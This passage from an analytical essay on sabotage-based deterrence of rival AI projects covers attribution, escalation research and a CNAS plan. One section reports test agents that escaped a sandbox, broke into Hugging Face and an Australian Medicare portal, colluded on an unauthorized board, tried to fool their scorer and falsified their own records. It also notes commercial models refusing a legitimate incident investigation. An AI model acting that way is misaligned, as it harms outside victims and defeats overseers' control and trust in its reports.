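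The group had also begun building a replacement network before the takedown, and used it more heavily afterward. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes this second network, which Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, had tracked for about three years. The hackers assembled chains of hacked devices for short sessions and then took the chains apart. The lead researcher said that the group could rebuild a chain "in less than two minutes," according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026).

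Other groups rebuild quickly too. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) describes a relay network, linked to a different Chinese group, that researchers exposed twice. The network was running on new servers within a month after the old ones went offline.

These relays are disposable, but access to the victims they are used to reach looks more valuable. Help Net Security quotes Black Lotus Labs as saying that the relays "protected valuable access," and the group used at least four previously unknown flaws in campaigns against carefully chosen targets. The hackers also returned to the same organizations for years to renew their stolen logins, which suggests they did not expect to get in again easily. A security strategist quoted in ITPro's *Security experts sound alarm over 'expanded' China-linked botnet* similarly says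 that access already in place is worth far more than access sought during a crisis.

Some evidence suggests that the group can also replace victims. Black Lotus Labs' monitoring has led to hundreds of notifications to victims over three years. Lee said that hackers who gain initial access for the group exploit newly disclosed flaws within 48 hours. But a state that wants to disrupt American infrastructure can turn to thousands of other targets if it loses access to one utility, while a state that wants to stop a particular AI project has to get back into that project or its few essential suppliers.

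### Warning without giving the access away

A government could try to rely on its reputation to deter rivals. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some deterrent benefit when the world learned about Stuxnet and when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. Both disclosures were unintended, and US officials objected strongly to them because they compromised secret methods. A reputation also comes from past operations against other targets, so it may make a rival generally cautious without convincing it that this year's training run is vulnerable.

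A harmless break-in at a minor target would give more current evidence. But minor targets tend to be poorly defended, so breaking into a supplier's website does little to show that the attacker could break into a guarded data center. The victim may also mistake the break-in for the start of a larger attack, or blame someone else. A demonstration against the main target would be more convincing, but it would use up some of the access it demonstrated.

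The naval strategist Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, observes that governments can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. Green and Long describe how it fed the Soviets misleading technical information while letting them learn that the aircraft were effective. This is harder with computer intrusion because the demonstration takes place on the victim's own machines, which the victim can examine afterward. Volt Typhoon has erased logs to hinder this, but investigators still worked out much of what it did.

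General threats reveal the least about a state's secret access. The United States has said that it will answer cyberattacks at a time and place of its choosing, using whatever instruments of power are appropriate. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that vague cyber threats alone are not credible because they look like bluffs, although a weak state may gain some deterrence by sounding like a strong one. The American statement is credible because of forces that the United States can display, such as aircraft and missiles. The same statement would be less credible from a state with few such forces, however good its hackers were. If a threat to stop an AI project depends on fear of missiles, it loses the main advantage of sabotage, which is that leaders can use it without threatening a war.

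Published tests of AI hacking may offer another way to warn a rival. If everyone knows that the best models can find unknown flaws in hardened software, a government with such a model doesn't have to reveal a particular flaw to be taken seriously. But the tests also give the rival a reason to improve its defenses, and they can't show that anyone has access to its network.

### Deterrence or repair

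The visible American response to Volt Typhoon has been to make repairs and act against the hackers' tools rather than give way. After the relay takedown and the 2024 findings, CISA and its partners urged infrastructure leaders to act. In April 2026, American and British agencies published advice on defending against covert relay networks, according to Jamison's *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory* (2026). The Justice Department seized internet domains linked to another Chinese group in August, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*. The White House also declared an emergency that month over foreign-made equipment for the power grid, but the opinion column that describes the order, The Blaze's *China’s hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), doesn't tie it to Volt Typhoon.

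None of this is a concession over Taiwan, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the threat has failed, since a president who held back because of the power grid would have good reason not to admit it. A crisis over Taiwan would be a better test, because American leaders would have to decide whether to risk blackouts at home. China may also have wanted the access mainly to slow American forces in a war. In that case it was preparing to use force rather than to deter, and any deterrent effect came only after the Americans found the hackers and publicized them.

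The Volt Typhoon campaign shows that a threat based on secret access can survive exposure. Nearly three years after the first takedown, researchers were still finding new victims, so repairs had not ended the intrusions. The United States has had to defend thousands of organizations, many of them short of money and skilled staff. But an AI company that received a warning about its own network would have far less to search and much more reason to hurry, and it could pause a training run while it looked.

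## The Hugging Face break-in and the problem of knowing who attacked

Unlike someone who makes a threat, most intruders don't identify themselves, so the victim has to work out who they are from the traces they leave. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face had to identify its intruders this way after a break-in, and they turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

### What each company knew, and when

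Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, an intruder broke into some of the systems behind the site, stole logins and spread to other machines. The company removed the intruder and announced the break-in on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company did not know whose system it was or which AI model it ran on, and it reported the case to law enforcement.

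Hugging Face investigated the break-in with AI agents, which went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It learned in detail what the intruder had done, but not who was behind it.

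OpenAI knew even less at that point. It had been running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. On July 8, agents escaped their isolated environment, and some searched the internet for anything that would help them pass. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity in its own network, but it did not connect that activity with Hugging Face.

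OpenAI made the connection on July 20. Its responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins while dealing with the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same account. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its own agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs. On June 27, for example, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. If the American government had asked OpenAI on July 14 whether it was attacking Hugging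 Face, the company would probably have denied it in good faith.

### From the machine to the motive

To attribute an attack, an investigator has to find the computers it came from and the organization that controlled them. A government deciding how to respond also needs to know what that organization intended.

An investigator with only the technical evidence in this case could have suspected the wrong people. The agents ran the attack from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. They kept stolen material in an account belonging to a user of another service, and they used Hugging Face users' logins. Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server, but that alone could have meant that OpenAI was another victim. The companies worked out who was responsible within four days of the announcement because OpenAI searched its own records and Hugging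 Face was willing to compare findings.

The agents' motive took longer to establish. Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack and concluded that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to the test, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI (2026) had said much the same on July 21. Six weeks after the attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

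Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents had thought and done. This was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also been practicing ways to tamper with their own records, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

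On July 21, before any of this, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI was another American company and had come forward on its own. A rival government would have had less reason to accept the explanation, and even the independent report might not have persuaded it, since OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential material before publication.

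### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from official emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia), it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs.

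OpenAI notified the agency responsible for Medicare on September 10, using an email address meant for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

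The Australian government had not detected the intrusion on its own. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal held only aggregated figures, but that the prime minister warned the agent's activity might have affected three other government health websites. Australia, an American ally, responded by complaining to OpenAI's chief executive and setting up a task force. If Chinese investigators had instead found the same traces in a ministry's records months later, with no email from OpenAI to explain them, they would very likely have taken the agent for an American spy.

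### An intruder in the middle of a training run

An intrusion into an AI company may be sabotage, espionage, crime or an accident caused by another developer's agents. These can look alike for days, because each may involve collecting logins and exploring the network. But the victim would need to respond to each differently.

| Explanation | What the intruder is after | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
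| Sabotage | A failed or delayed training run | Removing the intruder, or giving up the project if the attacker would accept that |
| Espionage | Model weights, code or plans | Removing the intruder |
| Crime | Money | Removing the intruder, or possibly paying |
| Accident | Whatever would complete the agents' task | Telling the developer, which can shut the agents down |

Imagine that a Chinese lab finds an intruder on day 40 of a 90-day training run. The traffic comes from a server that a university in a third country rents. Officials guess that intrusions like this are espionage 50 percent of the time, crime 30 percent, sabotage 10 percent and accidents 10 percent. Engineers then discover that the intruder has altered some of the checkpoints. Suppose that saboteurs would do this 60 percent of the time, criminals and stray agents 10 percent of the time, and spies, who want to stay unnoticed,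 only 5 percent of the time. The probability of sabotage is then

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.48.

If the officials think the United States would be responsible for three-quarters of such sabotage, the chance that it sabotaged this run is 36 percent, which is a weak basis for retaliation no matter how damning the altered checkpoints look.

If the same intruder were found in an American lab, U.S. officials would start with different odds. After years of dealing with Volt Typhoon, they might assign 50 percent to espionage, 30 percent to sabotage, 15 percent to crime and 5 percent to an accident. The same altered checkpoints would raise sabotage to 80 percent and leave about 2 percent for an accident. All these figures are invented, but they show how two governments could draw very different conclusions from identical evidence. If the intrusion were actually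 a Chinese company's test gone wrong, the American officials would have almost ruled out the correct explanation. Schneier makes a similar point about the Hugging Face break-in, which he thinks would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company.

In either country, the lab's best first move would be to pause the run, protect its clean checkpoints and investigate. Pausing for a week or two would set the lab back in a race, but retaliating against the wrong country would do much more harm. The harder problem is that the lab probably couldn't get the kind of help Hugging Face got. To compare stolen logins with a foreign developer, it would have to reveal details of its training network to people who might pass them to their own intelligence agencies. The developer would have to admit to a rival government that its own agents had broken into a strategic project.

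### Whether MAIM can do without attribution

Hendrycks and Khoja, who regard MAIM as preemption, argue that sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who did it. They are right that the damage alone can have this effect, because a government that has lost two training runs will probably expect less from a third.

Accidents and crime could add to this effect. Suppose rivals' sabotage would ruin a forbidden project 80 percent of the time and never touch a permitted one. If accidents and crime also ruin one project in five, whether or not it is forbidden, the forbidden project fails 84 percent of the time and the permitted one 20 percent. Holding back then lowers a state's risk of failure by 64 percentage points instead of 80.

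The victim also has to connect the damage with its own choices. A government that blames a failed run on poor security will improve its security and try again. Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used and replaced the affected logins, while OpenAI rebuilt compromised systems and restricted what its agents could reach. These were sensible responses to an accident. A state would do much the same after a rival sabotaged its project if nobody told it why.

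Even a state that suspected an attack was a warning would not know whose red line it had crossed. Suppose one rival objects to intelligence recursion and another to any training run above a certain size. The state stops its automated research, which satisfies the first rival, but then loses another run to an attack by the second, or by a criminal gang. It will probably conclude that complying doesn't end the attacks, even though the first rival has stopped attacking.

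Third parties could exploit this confusion. A government that feared both American and Chinese AI could sabotage one country's project and let that country blame the other. It might not have to forge much evidence, because under MAIM each side already expects the other to attack. When intrusion is cheap, more states, companies and criminals could try this.

Deliberate attackers could also claim that an attack was a mistake. 杨 and 张 warn in *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI World War") that if the United States and China can't tell whether an attack was intended, the ambiguity may provoke retaliation or give deliberate attackers cover. Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents got into outside systems. These cases make the excuse more plausible.

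A saboteur could avoid much of this by privately telling the victim's government that it was responsible, what it objected to and what would make it stop. A third party would struggle to fake a message sent through official channels. But the saboteur would give up its deniability and risk retaliation.

### Hotlines and human control

On September 25, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an AI incident channel with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November. The Medicare news had broken during the visit. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) argues that this news raised the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them.

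The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals for such cases that two participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue published shortly before the visit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that only humans should have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, red lines around nuclear systems, and protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments can't use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

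Sisson's rule would reduce the danger that a military AI system starts an attack by itself. It would not have prevented either OpenAI incident, because nobody had ordered those agents to attack anyone. A government could keep its promise to let only humans decide to attack, and a company on its territory could still accidentally break into a rival's lab.

Jiang's hotline fits these accidents better. A government could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. During the Hugging Face attack and for a week afterward, the American government could not have said the attack was accidental, because OpenAI itself didn't know. It might have denied any American involvement and later had to retract the denial, which would then have looked like a lie.

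A hotline between governments therefore depends on companies reporting incidents quickly to their own government. In early September, no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these, according to Fortune (2026). The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and two days for the most severe. OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare incident at least 29 days after recording it.

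A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and that China's leadership may need days or longer to agree on a response. A response that slow would be useless if an AI system had interfered with nuclear command and leaders had only minutes to decide. A lab that can pause its training run has more time, so even a slow channel could help.

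Governments have also arranged to help with each other's investigations before. 杨 and 张 recall that in 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property by hacking for commercial gain, and set up ways to exchange information and assist investigations. The number of attacks that security companies traced to groups in China then fell sharply, although the decline had begun before the agreement and may have reflected a reorganization inside China.

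Preparing for sabotage would make such cooperation harder. A government reporting an accident would need its rival to believe that the intruder was unconnected to the arsenal of cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build. It could support this claim by sharing the agents' records, as OpenAI did with the outside investigators, but the rival would also learn from them how the government's best models attack.

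## Wargames and the record of escalation after cyberattacks

A government that has identified its attacker must still decide whether to retaliate, and how hard. Critics of MAIM fear that a sabotaged state would retaliate with a more severe attack, and that the two sides would keep escalating until they were at war. Political scientists have looked for this pattern in past cyberattacks, surveys and wargames, and have mostly not found it. Their findings are reassuring only to the extent that sabotaging an AI project resembles the attacks they studied.

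### How often states have hit back

A Cato Institute study by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen covers 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Victims answered 89 of them, or 33 percent, with a cyber operation of their own within a year. In 54 of those 89 cases the response was minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the other 35 involved American operations against Russian and Chinese hackers who had repeatedly targeted the United States. Victims rarely responded with anything more severe than the original attack.

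Valeriano and Jensen think cyber operations can even ease a crisis. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, floods of junk traffic hit Turkish banks and government websites, which was much less dangerous than a missile strike would have been. But escalation may have been rare partly because the operations gave victims little to avenge. Only 11 of the 272 operations in the same data won even a temporary concession, and all 11 came alongside other pressure such as sanctions or military threats.

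Valeriano and several colleagues later extended the data to 2020. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes the resulting set of 433 incidents. Espionage makes up 61 percent, simple disruption 28 percent, and more serious attacks that degrade the target's systems 10.7 percent, or about 46 incidents. No incident scored above six on a severity scale where ten means mass death.

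Researchers can count only disclosed operations, so a government that retaliates secretly will look restrained. The totals also depend on which incidents a dataset includes. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, a European collection with different inclusion rules, lists 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024. A bigger problem is that states choose which attacks to launch. If they avoided the ones they expected to start a war, the record shows that they judged well what they could get away with, but it provides little evidence about the attacks they avoided.

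### Why hacking is a poor way to escalate

Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, explain the record by how cyber operations work. They give four reasons why a cyberattack seldom leads to a stronger response:

1. The victim may have no suitable way to hit back when it wants to, because getting into an important target takes long preparation.
2. The effects of a cyber response are uncertain, usually limited and often reversible.
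3. Using an access reveals it, which may cost the victim a valuable source of intelligence.
4. The original attack seldom does enough harm to justify missiles or bombs.

Borghard and Lonergan compare a cyberattack on the power grid with Hurricane Sandy, which cut off power to more than 8.5 million people in 2012. About 50 Americans died from the long outages. The 2015 cyberattack on Ukrainian power companies affected 225,000 customers for several hours, with no reported deaths. Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases in which a state had answered hacking with physical force, and both were against non-state groups. The United States struck the Islamic State, and Israel struck Hamas.

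They also argue that hacking slows a crisis down, because the attacker has to find new ways in after each exchange, and the pause gives leaders time to talk.

Borghard and Lonergan think the main danger arises when the stakes are high and at least one side wants to escalate, an exception that matters for MAIM. A government in that position may have no cyber option ready and use conventional weapons instead. Easier intrusion would make this less likely, because the government could find a cyber option faster. It would also shorten the pauses between exchanges.

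### What people choose in surveys

*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a survey experiment in which 800 people recruited online chose how to respond to an international crisis. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent escalatory offensive options. The researchers also ran crisis games in which players representing Beijing preferred to gather intelligence and lobby other governments while they waited.

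According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a 2019 study by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that the public was less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with identical effects, and nobody is sure why. If the finding applies to AI, a government that ruined a data center through its cooling controls would face less public anger than one that bombed it.

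The amount of damage still matters. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* reports a survey by Leal and Musgrave in which people wanted harsher retaliation as the harm increased. They thought billions of dollars in economic damage deserved about the same response as several deaths, and they cared less about who the victim was. A leading AI project could easily lose billions without anyone being hurt, and based on these results, the public might want about as much retaliation as if several people had died.

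Members of the public don't decide whether to retaliate, and they answer surveys without the strain of running a country in a crisis. Surveys are more useful for estimating how much political pressure a leader would face. A secret attack on a training run might create little political pressure, because the public would never hear about it.

### A wargame about nuclear command

Wargames come closer to a real decision because groups have to debate and agree on a plan. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 71 percent were American.

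Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirs up a revolt in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a way to hack the neighbor's nuclear command system that would probably stop the neighbor from launching, and a vulnerability meant that the neighbor could do the same to the team. In the instructions, the researchers described both in nearly identical terms and warned that nobody knew how long the access or its effects would last.

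| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | none given | none given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none given | none given | 0% |

Many theorists had expected the vulnerable teams to be more likely to use nuclear weapons, since a state that fears losing control of its weapons has a reason to fire them first. No team gave that reason for using nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, most of the players who had only a vulnerability said it made them more cautious about nuclear use, and nearly half said so in the second.

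Teams with an exploit took more risks. They trusted it despite the warnings, and many planned to use it alongside other means of destroying the neighbor's nuclear weapons. Of the 43 teams that wrote about disabling those weapons in the second scenario, 39 planned to use hacking, and 19 of these added other kinds of attack. A little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

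The nuclear results rest on few cases. If the four groups were about the same size, 21 percent is roughly six teams, and the gap between 21 and 11 percent could easily be due to chance. The figures for exploit use are more reliable and bear more directly on MAIM. In the first scenario, teams that were vulnerable themselves used their exploit about half as often as teams that weren't, which is the kind of restraint MAIM is meant to produce. In the second scenario that restraint disappeared, and 92 percent of the vulnerable teams attacked. Mutual vulnerability seems to have restrained players while they thought they could still manage the crisis, but not once they feared a nuclear strike.

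An AI crisis would differ because hacking a nuclear command system might stop the victim from retaliating, while sabotaging a training run would leave all of the victim's missiles intact. A saboteur should therefore be more cautious than these players were. The game also had no live opponent and ended once the team had written its plan, so it measured willingness to attack but not how the victim would respond.

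Designers of wargames about AI have mostly studied other questions. In the two AI race exercises that Abecassis described, the sides kept secretly sabotaging each other while continuing to race. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* cites a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command systems. Nobody has reported an experiment as large as Schneider's that randomly gives some teams an exploit against a rival's AI project.

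### Whether the restraint would carry over

The past attacks were easy to tolerate because they were small, reversible or hard to attribute. A maiming attack with these features would probably be tolerated too, but it would do little to keep a rival from building superintelligence. If the developer can resume from yesterday's checkpoint, it has no reason to start a war and hardly any reason to give up the project. An attack that made the developer lose the race would deprive its government of something it may consider vital. The record is therefore least reassuring about the kind of sabotage that would work best as denial.

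The record is also thin for serious attacks. Suppose that none of the 46 or so degrading attacks led to an armed response, which fits what Borghard and Lonergan found. The true risk could still be fairly high. If each attack had a 6 percent chance of bringing an armed response, all 46 would pass without one about 6 percent of the time. An earlier example needed nine successful attacks to delay a rival by six months. At 6 percent each, the chance of at least one armed response to the nine is

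1 − 0.94⁹ = 0.43.

The real risk may be far lower, but the data can't rule out a risk this high, even if we generously assume that an attack on an AI project is no more provocative than past attacks.

In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and Jervis argue that cyber operations relieve pressure in peacetime because they give leaders an option short of violence, but become dangerous in an acute crisis, when there are more chances for provocation and mistakes. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* describes such a crisis as one with an important national stake, a heightened risk of war and little time. A rival on the verge of superintelligence would create at least the first and last of these conditions, whereas the ordinary rivalry of 2000 to 2020 usually involved none of them.

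The most likely response to a single covert attack on a training run is still a covert attack in return. This carries less risk than war, states that have responded at all have usually done so this way, and under MAIM the saboteur's own AI projects would be vulnerable to sabotage. The case for expecting restraint is weaker if the attacks are repeated or open, or if the victim believes it is about to lose permanently.

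### The nuclear threat in the background

The United States has kept open the possibility of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. Its 2010 and 2018 nuclear policy reviews both limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances." The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* added that these "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks," such as attacks on civilians, infrastructure, or nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. NTI, a nuclear security organization, called the addition unprecedented, while Pentagon officials said it clarified long-standing policy.

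A ruined training run would be hard to fit into this language. No civilians would be in danger, and the American public would find a nuclear response to lost computation absurd. An attack that cut a city's power to stop a data center would fit better, as would one that disabled computers the military relied on for warning.

The Biden administration's 2022 review left out the two sentences, although it said that nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of non-nuclear strategic attacks. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, was reviewing the guidance on how the military would use nuclear weapons, with more emphasis on short-range weapons in a regional war. The Greek site Newsbomb, summarizing a Washington Times story, reported that official policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons had not changed. The Insider, relaying NBC News, reported that the government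 had not yet made a formal decision. Officials described the plan mainly as an answer to Chinese or Russian nuclear use on a battlefield, so it gives a foreign saboteur little new information. A cautious saboteur would still have to allow for a small chance of a catastrophic response.

### Espionage that looks like preparation

Even if nobody intends to escalate, a state may react to an attack that isn't coming. James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* lists ways a state could wrongly conclude that an enemy was attacking its nuclear forces. For example, it could mistake espionage for an attack, or malicious code meant for ordinary military systems could accidentally spread to nuclear ones.

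The first mistake is easy to make because spying and sabotage begin the same way. Borghard and Lonergan cite a US Cyber Command planning estimate that reconnaissance, defense and attack share about the first 90 percent of their work, which is finding and pinning down a target.

MAIM would make this worse because it relies on espionage to monitor red lines. The closer a rival seems to be to intelligence recursion, the more urgently other states will want to look inside its labs, and the more its government will fear that the intruders are there to sabotage the labs. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and Cunningham, treats a crisis between the United States and China as the case where such risks should be most visible, because both sides would react more quickly than in normal times.

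Sabotage of an AI project could also spread by accident. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a 2026 article, Schneider argues that a network's layout affects which kind of escalation is likely. Having a few large hubs makes a deliberate attack more tempting, because the enemy can be fairly sure of the result. Mixing nuclear and conventional systems makes misunderstandings more likely. The large, unfortified data centers that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer are such hubs. If they also ran military software, code aimed at a training run could disable that software, and the victim might mistake this for the start of a war.

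### Access that may not last

A state that expects to lose its access to a rival's networks may attack before it knows whether it needs to. Acton calls the nuclear version of this "use-'em-before-you-lose-'em" pressure. Borghard and Lonergan reply that cyber operations have a "use it and lose it" quality, since an attack nearly always reveals the access. That gives a state reason to save its access for something important. But Borghard and Lonergan concede that the pressure to strike may exist when stakes are high, and few uses could matter more than stopping a rival's superintelligence.

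A simple comparison shows when the pressure wins. Suppose a rival's project will turn out to be dangerous with probability *d*. If it is dangerous and succeeds, the saboteur loses *L*. An attack costs the saboteur *K* in retaliation and diplomatic damage. It would work with probability *a* today but only *b* after the rival's next security overhaul. By waiting, the saboteur finds out whether the project is dangerous and can leave a harmless one alone. Attacking now is better if

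*d*(*a* − *b*)*L* > (1 − *d*)*K*.

The left side is the protection lost by waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from attacking a harmless project. With made-up values of 1,000 for *L*, 100 for *K*, 20 percent for *d* and 80 percent for *a*, the saboteur should attack at once if the overhaul would cut its chance of success below 40 percent, even though the project is probably harmless. If the saboteur puts the chance of danger at only 10 percent, waiting is slightly better even if the overhaul would shut it out completely.

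Cheap intrusion reduces this pressure if it lets the saboteur get back in, because *b* then stays close to *a*. The pressure increases if defenders gain more from AI than attackers do and a single overhaul can lock all intruders out. A lab that announces a major security upgrade during a crisis could therefore provoke the attack it is preparing for. Making the improvements gradually, and well before any rival thinks a red line is close, would be safer.

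The comparison assumes that the saboteur will learn the truth in time. If it expects to learn nothing by waiting, the case for an early attack is stronger.

### Responses faster than officials can judge

Some of the vulnerable teams in Schneider's wargame let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or planned for machines to do it, so that hacking the command system would no longer prevent retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the other side about this order. This makes the threat of retaliation more believable, but a software fault or a stray intruder could then start a nuclear war.

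AI developers will be tempted to do something similar on a smaller scale. An AI attacker can carry out thousands of steps over a weekend, so a company can't wait for a meeting before cutting off an infected machine. Letting software do that is ordinary defense, but it becomes dangerous when a government lets the software strike back at the computers an attack seems to come from, which may belong to an innocent third party.

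The breathing space that Borghard and Lonergan describe exists because each side needs time to prepare its next move. Healey and Jervis warn of feedback loops in which a cyber conflict grows while policymakers have fewer and fewer options. Automation could produce such a loop even if both sides' systems follow a rule of proportionate response. Suppose each system overestimates the severity of the last attack by 20 percent and replies in proportion to its estimate. If each reply takes an hour and officials need twelve hours to meet, the attacks will be about nine times as severe (1.2¹² ≈ 8.9) by the time they do. People may misjudge attacks just as badly, but they would probably make only one decision in that time.

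## A 2026 plan for sabotaging a rival's AGI: who attacks and who yields

Research on escalation mostly covers what happens after an attack. Before that, a state that is falling behind in AI has to decide whether to attack, and the leading state has to decide whether to give up its project first.

Writers on MAIM usually describe a scenario in which the United States leads and China attacks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considers the reverse, in which China leads and the United States attacks. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration. His report drew attention in September 2026 because it discusses bombing Chinese data centers.

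### What Stokes proposes

Stokes writes about AGI (roughly human-level AI) rather than superintelligence. He makes no forecast about AGI, although some press accounts said he called it inevitable. He assumes a world where AGI exists or soon will, and considers the choices in four phases: when both countries are pursuing it, when one is close to having it, when only one has it, and when both do.

A state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, according to a passage that Wilkins (2026) quotes and applies to the United States in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not bring large-scale retaliation. According to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg, he reasons that states already treat cyberattacks as more or less normal conduct below the threshold of war.

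The last option is to destroy the data centers with missiles and bombs. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as calling this the most dangerous option, with the highest risk of escalation. He notes that conventional munitions would be enough, but that bombing would cross a major threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

Stokes makes nine recommendations, and the one about intervention is for the government to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, though the headlines made the plan sound like a call to attack.

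Several of his own findings weaken the case for an attack. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might not always work. He finds that AGI does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. He also warns that his four phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI doesn't arrive at a distinct, visible moment. An American president might therefore have to bomb China, a nuclear power, over an advantage that might never materialize, without knowing how close China was to gaining it.

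Stokes also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Theft narrows the gap without destroying anything, so the leading country has less reason to retaliate. But sabotage would probably expose the hidden access that theft depends on.

### How a Chinese newspaper read it

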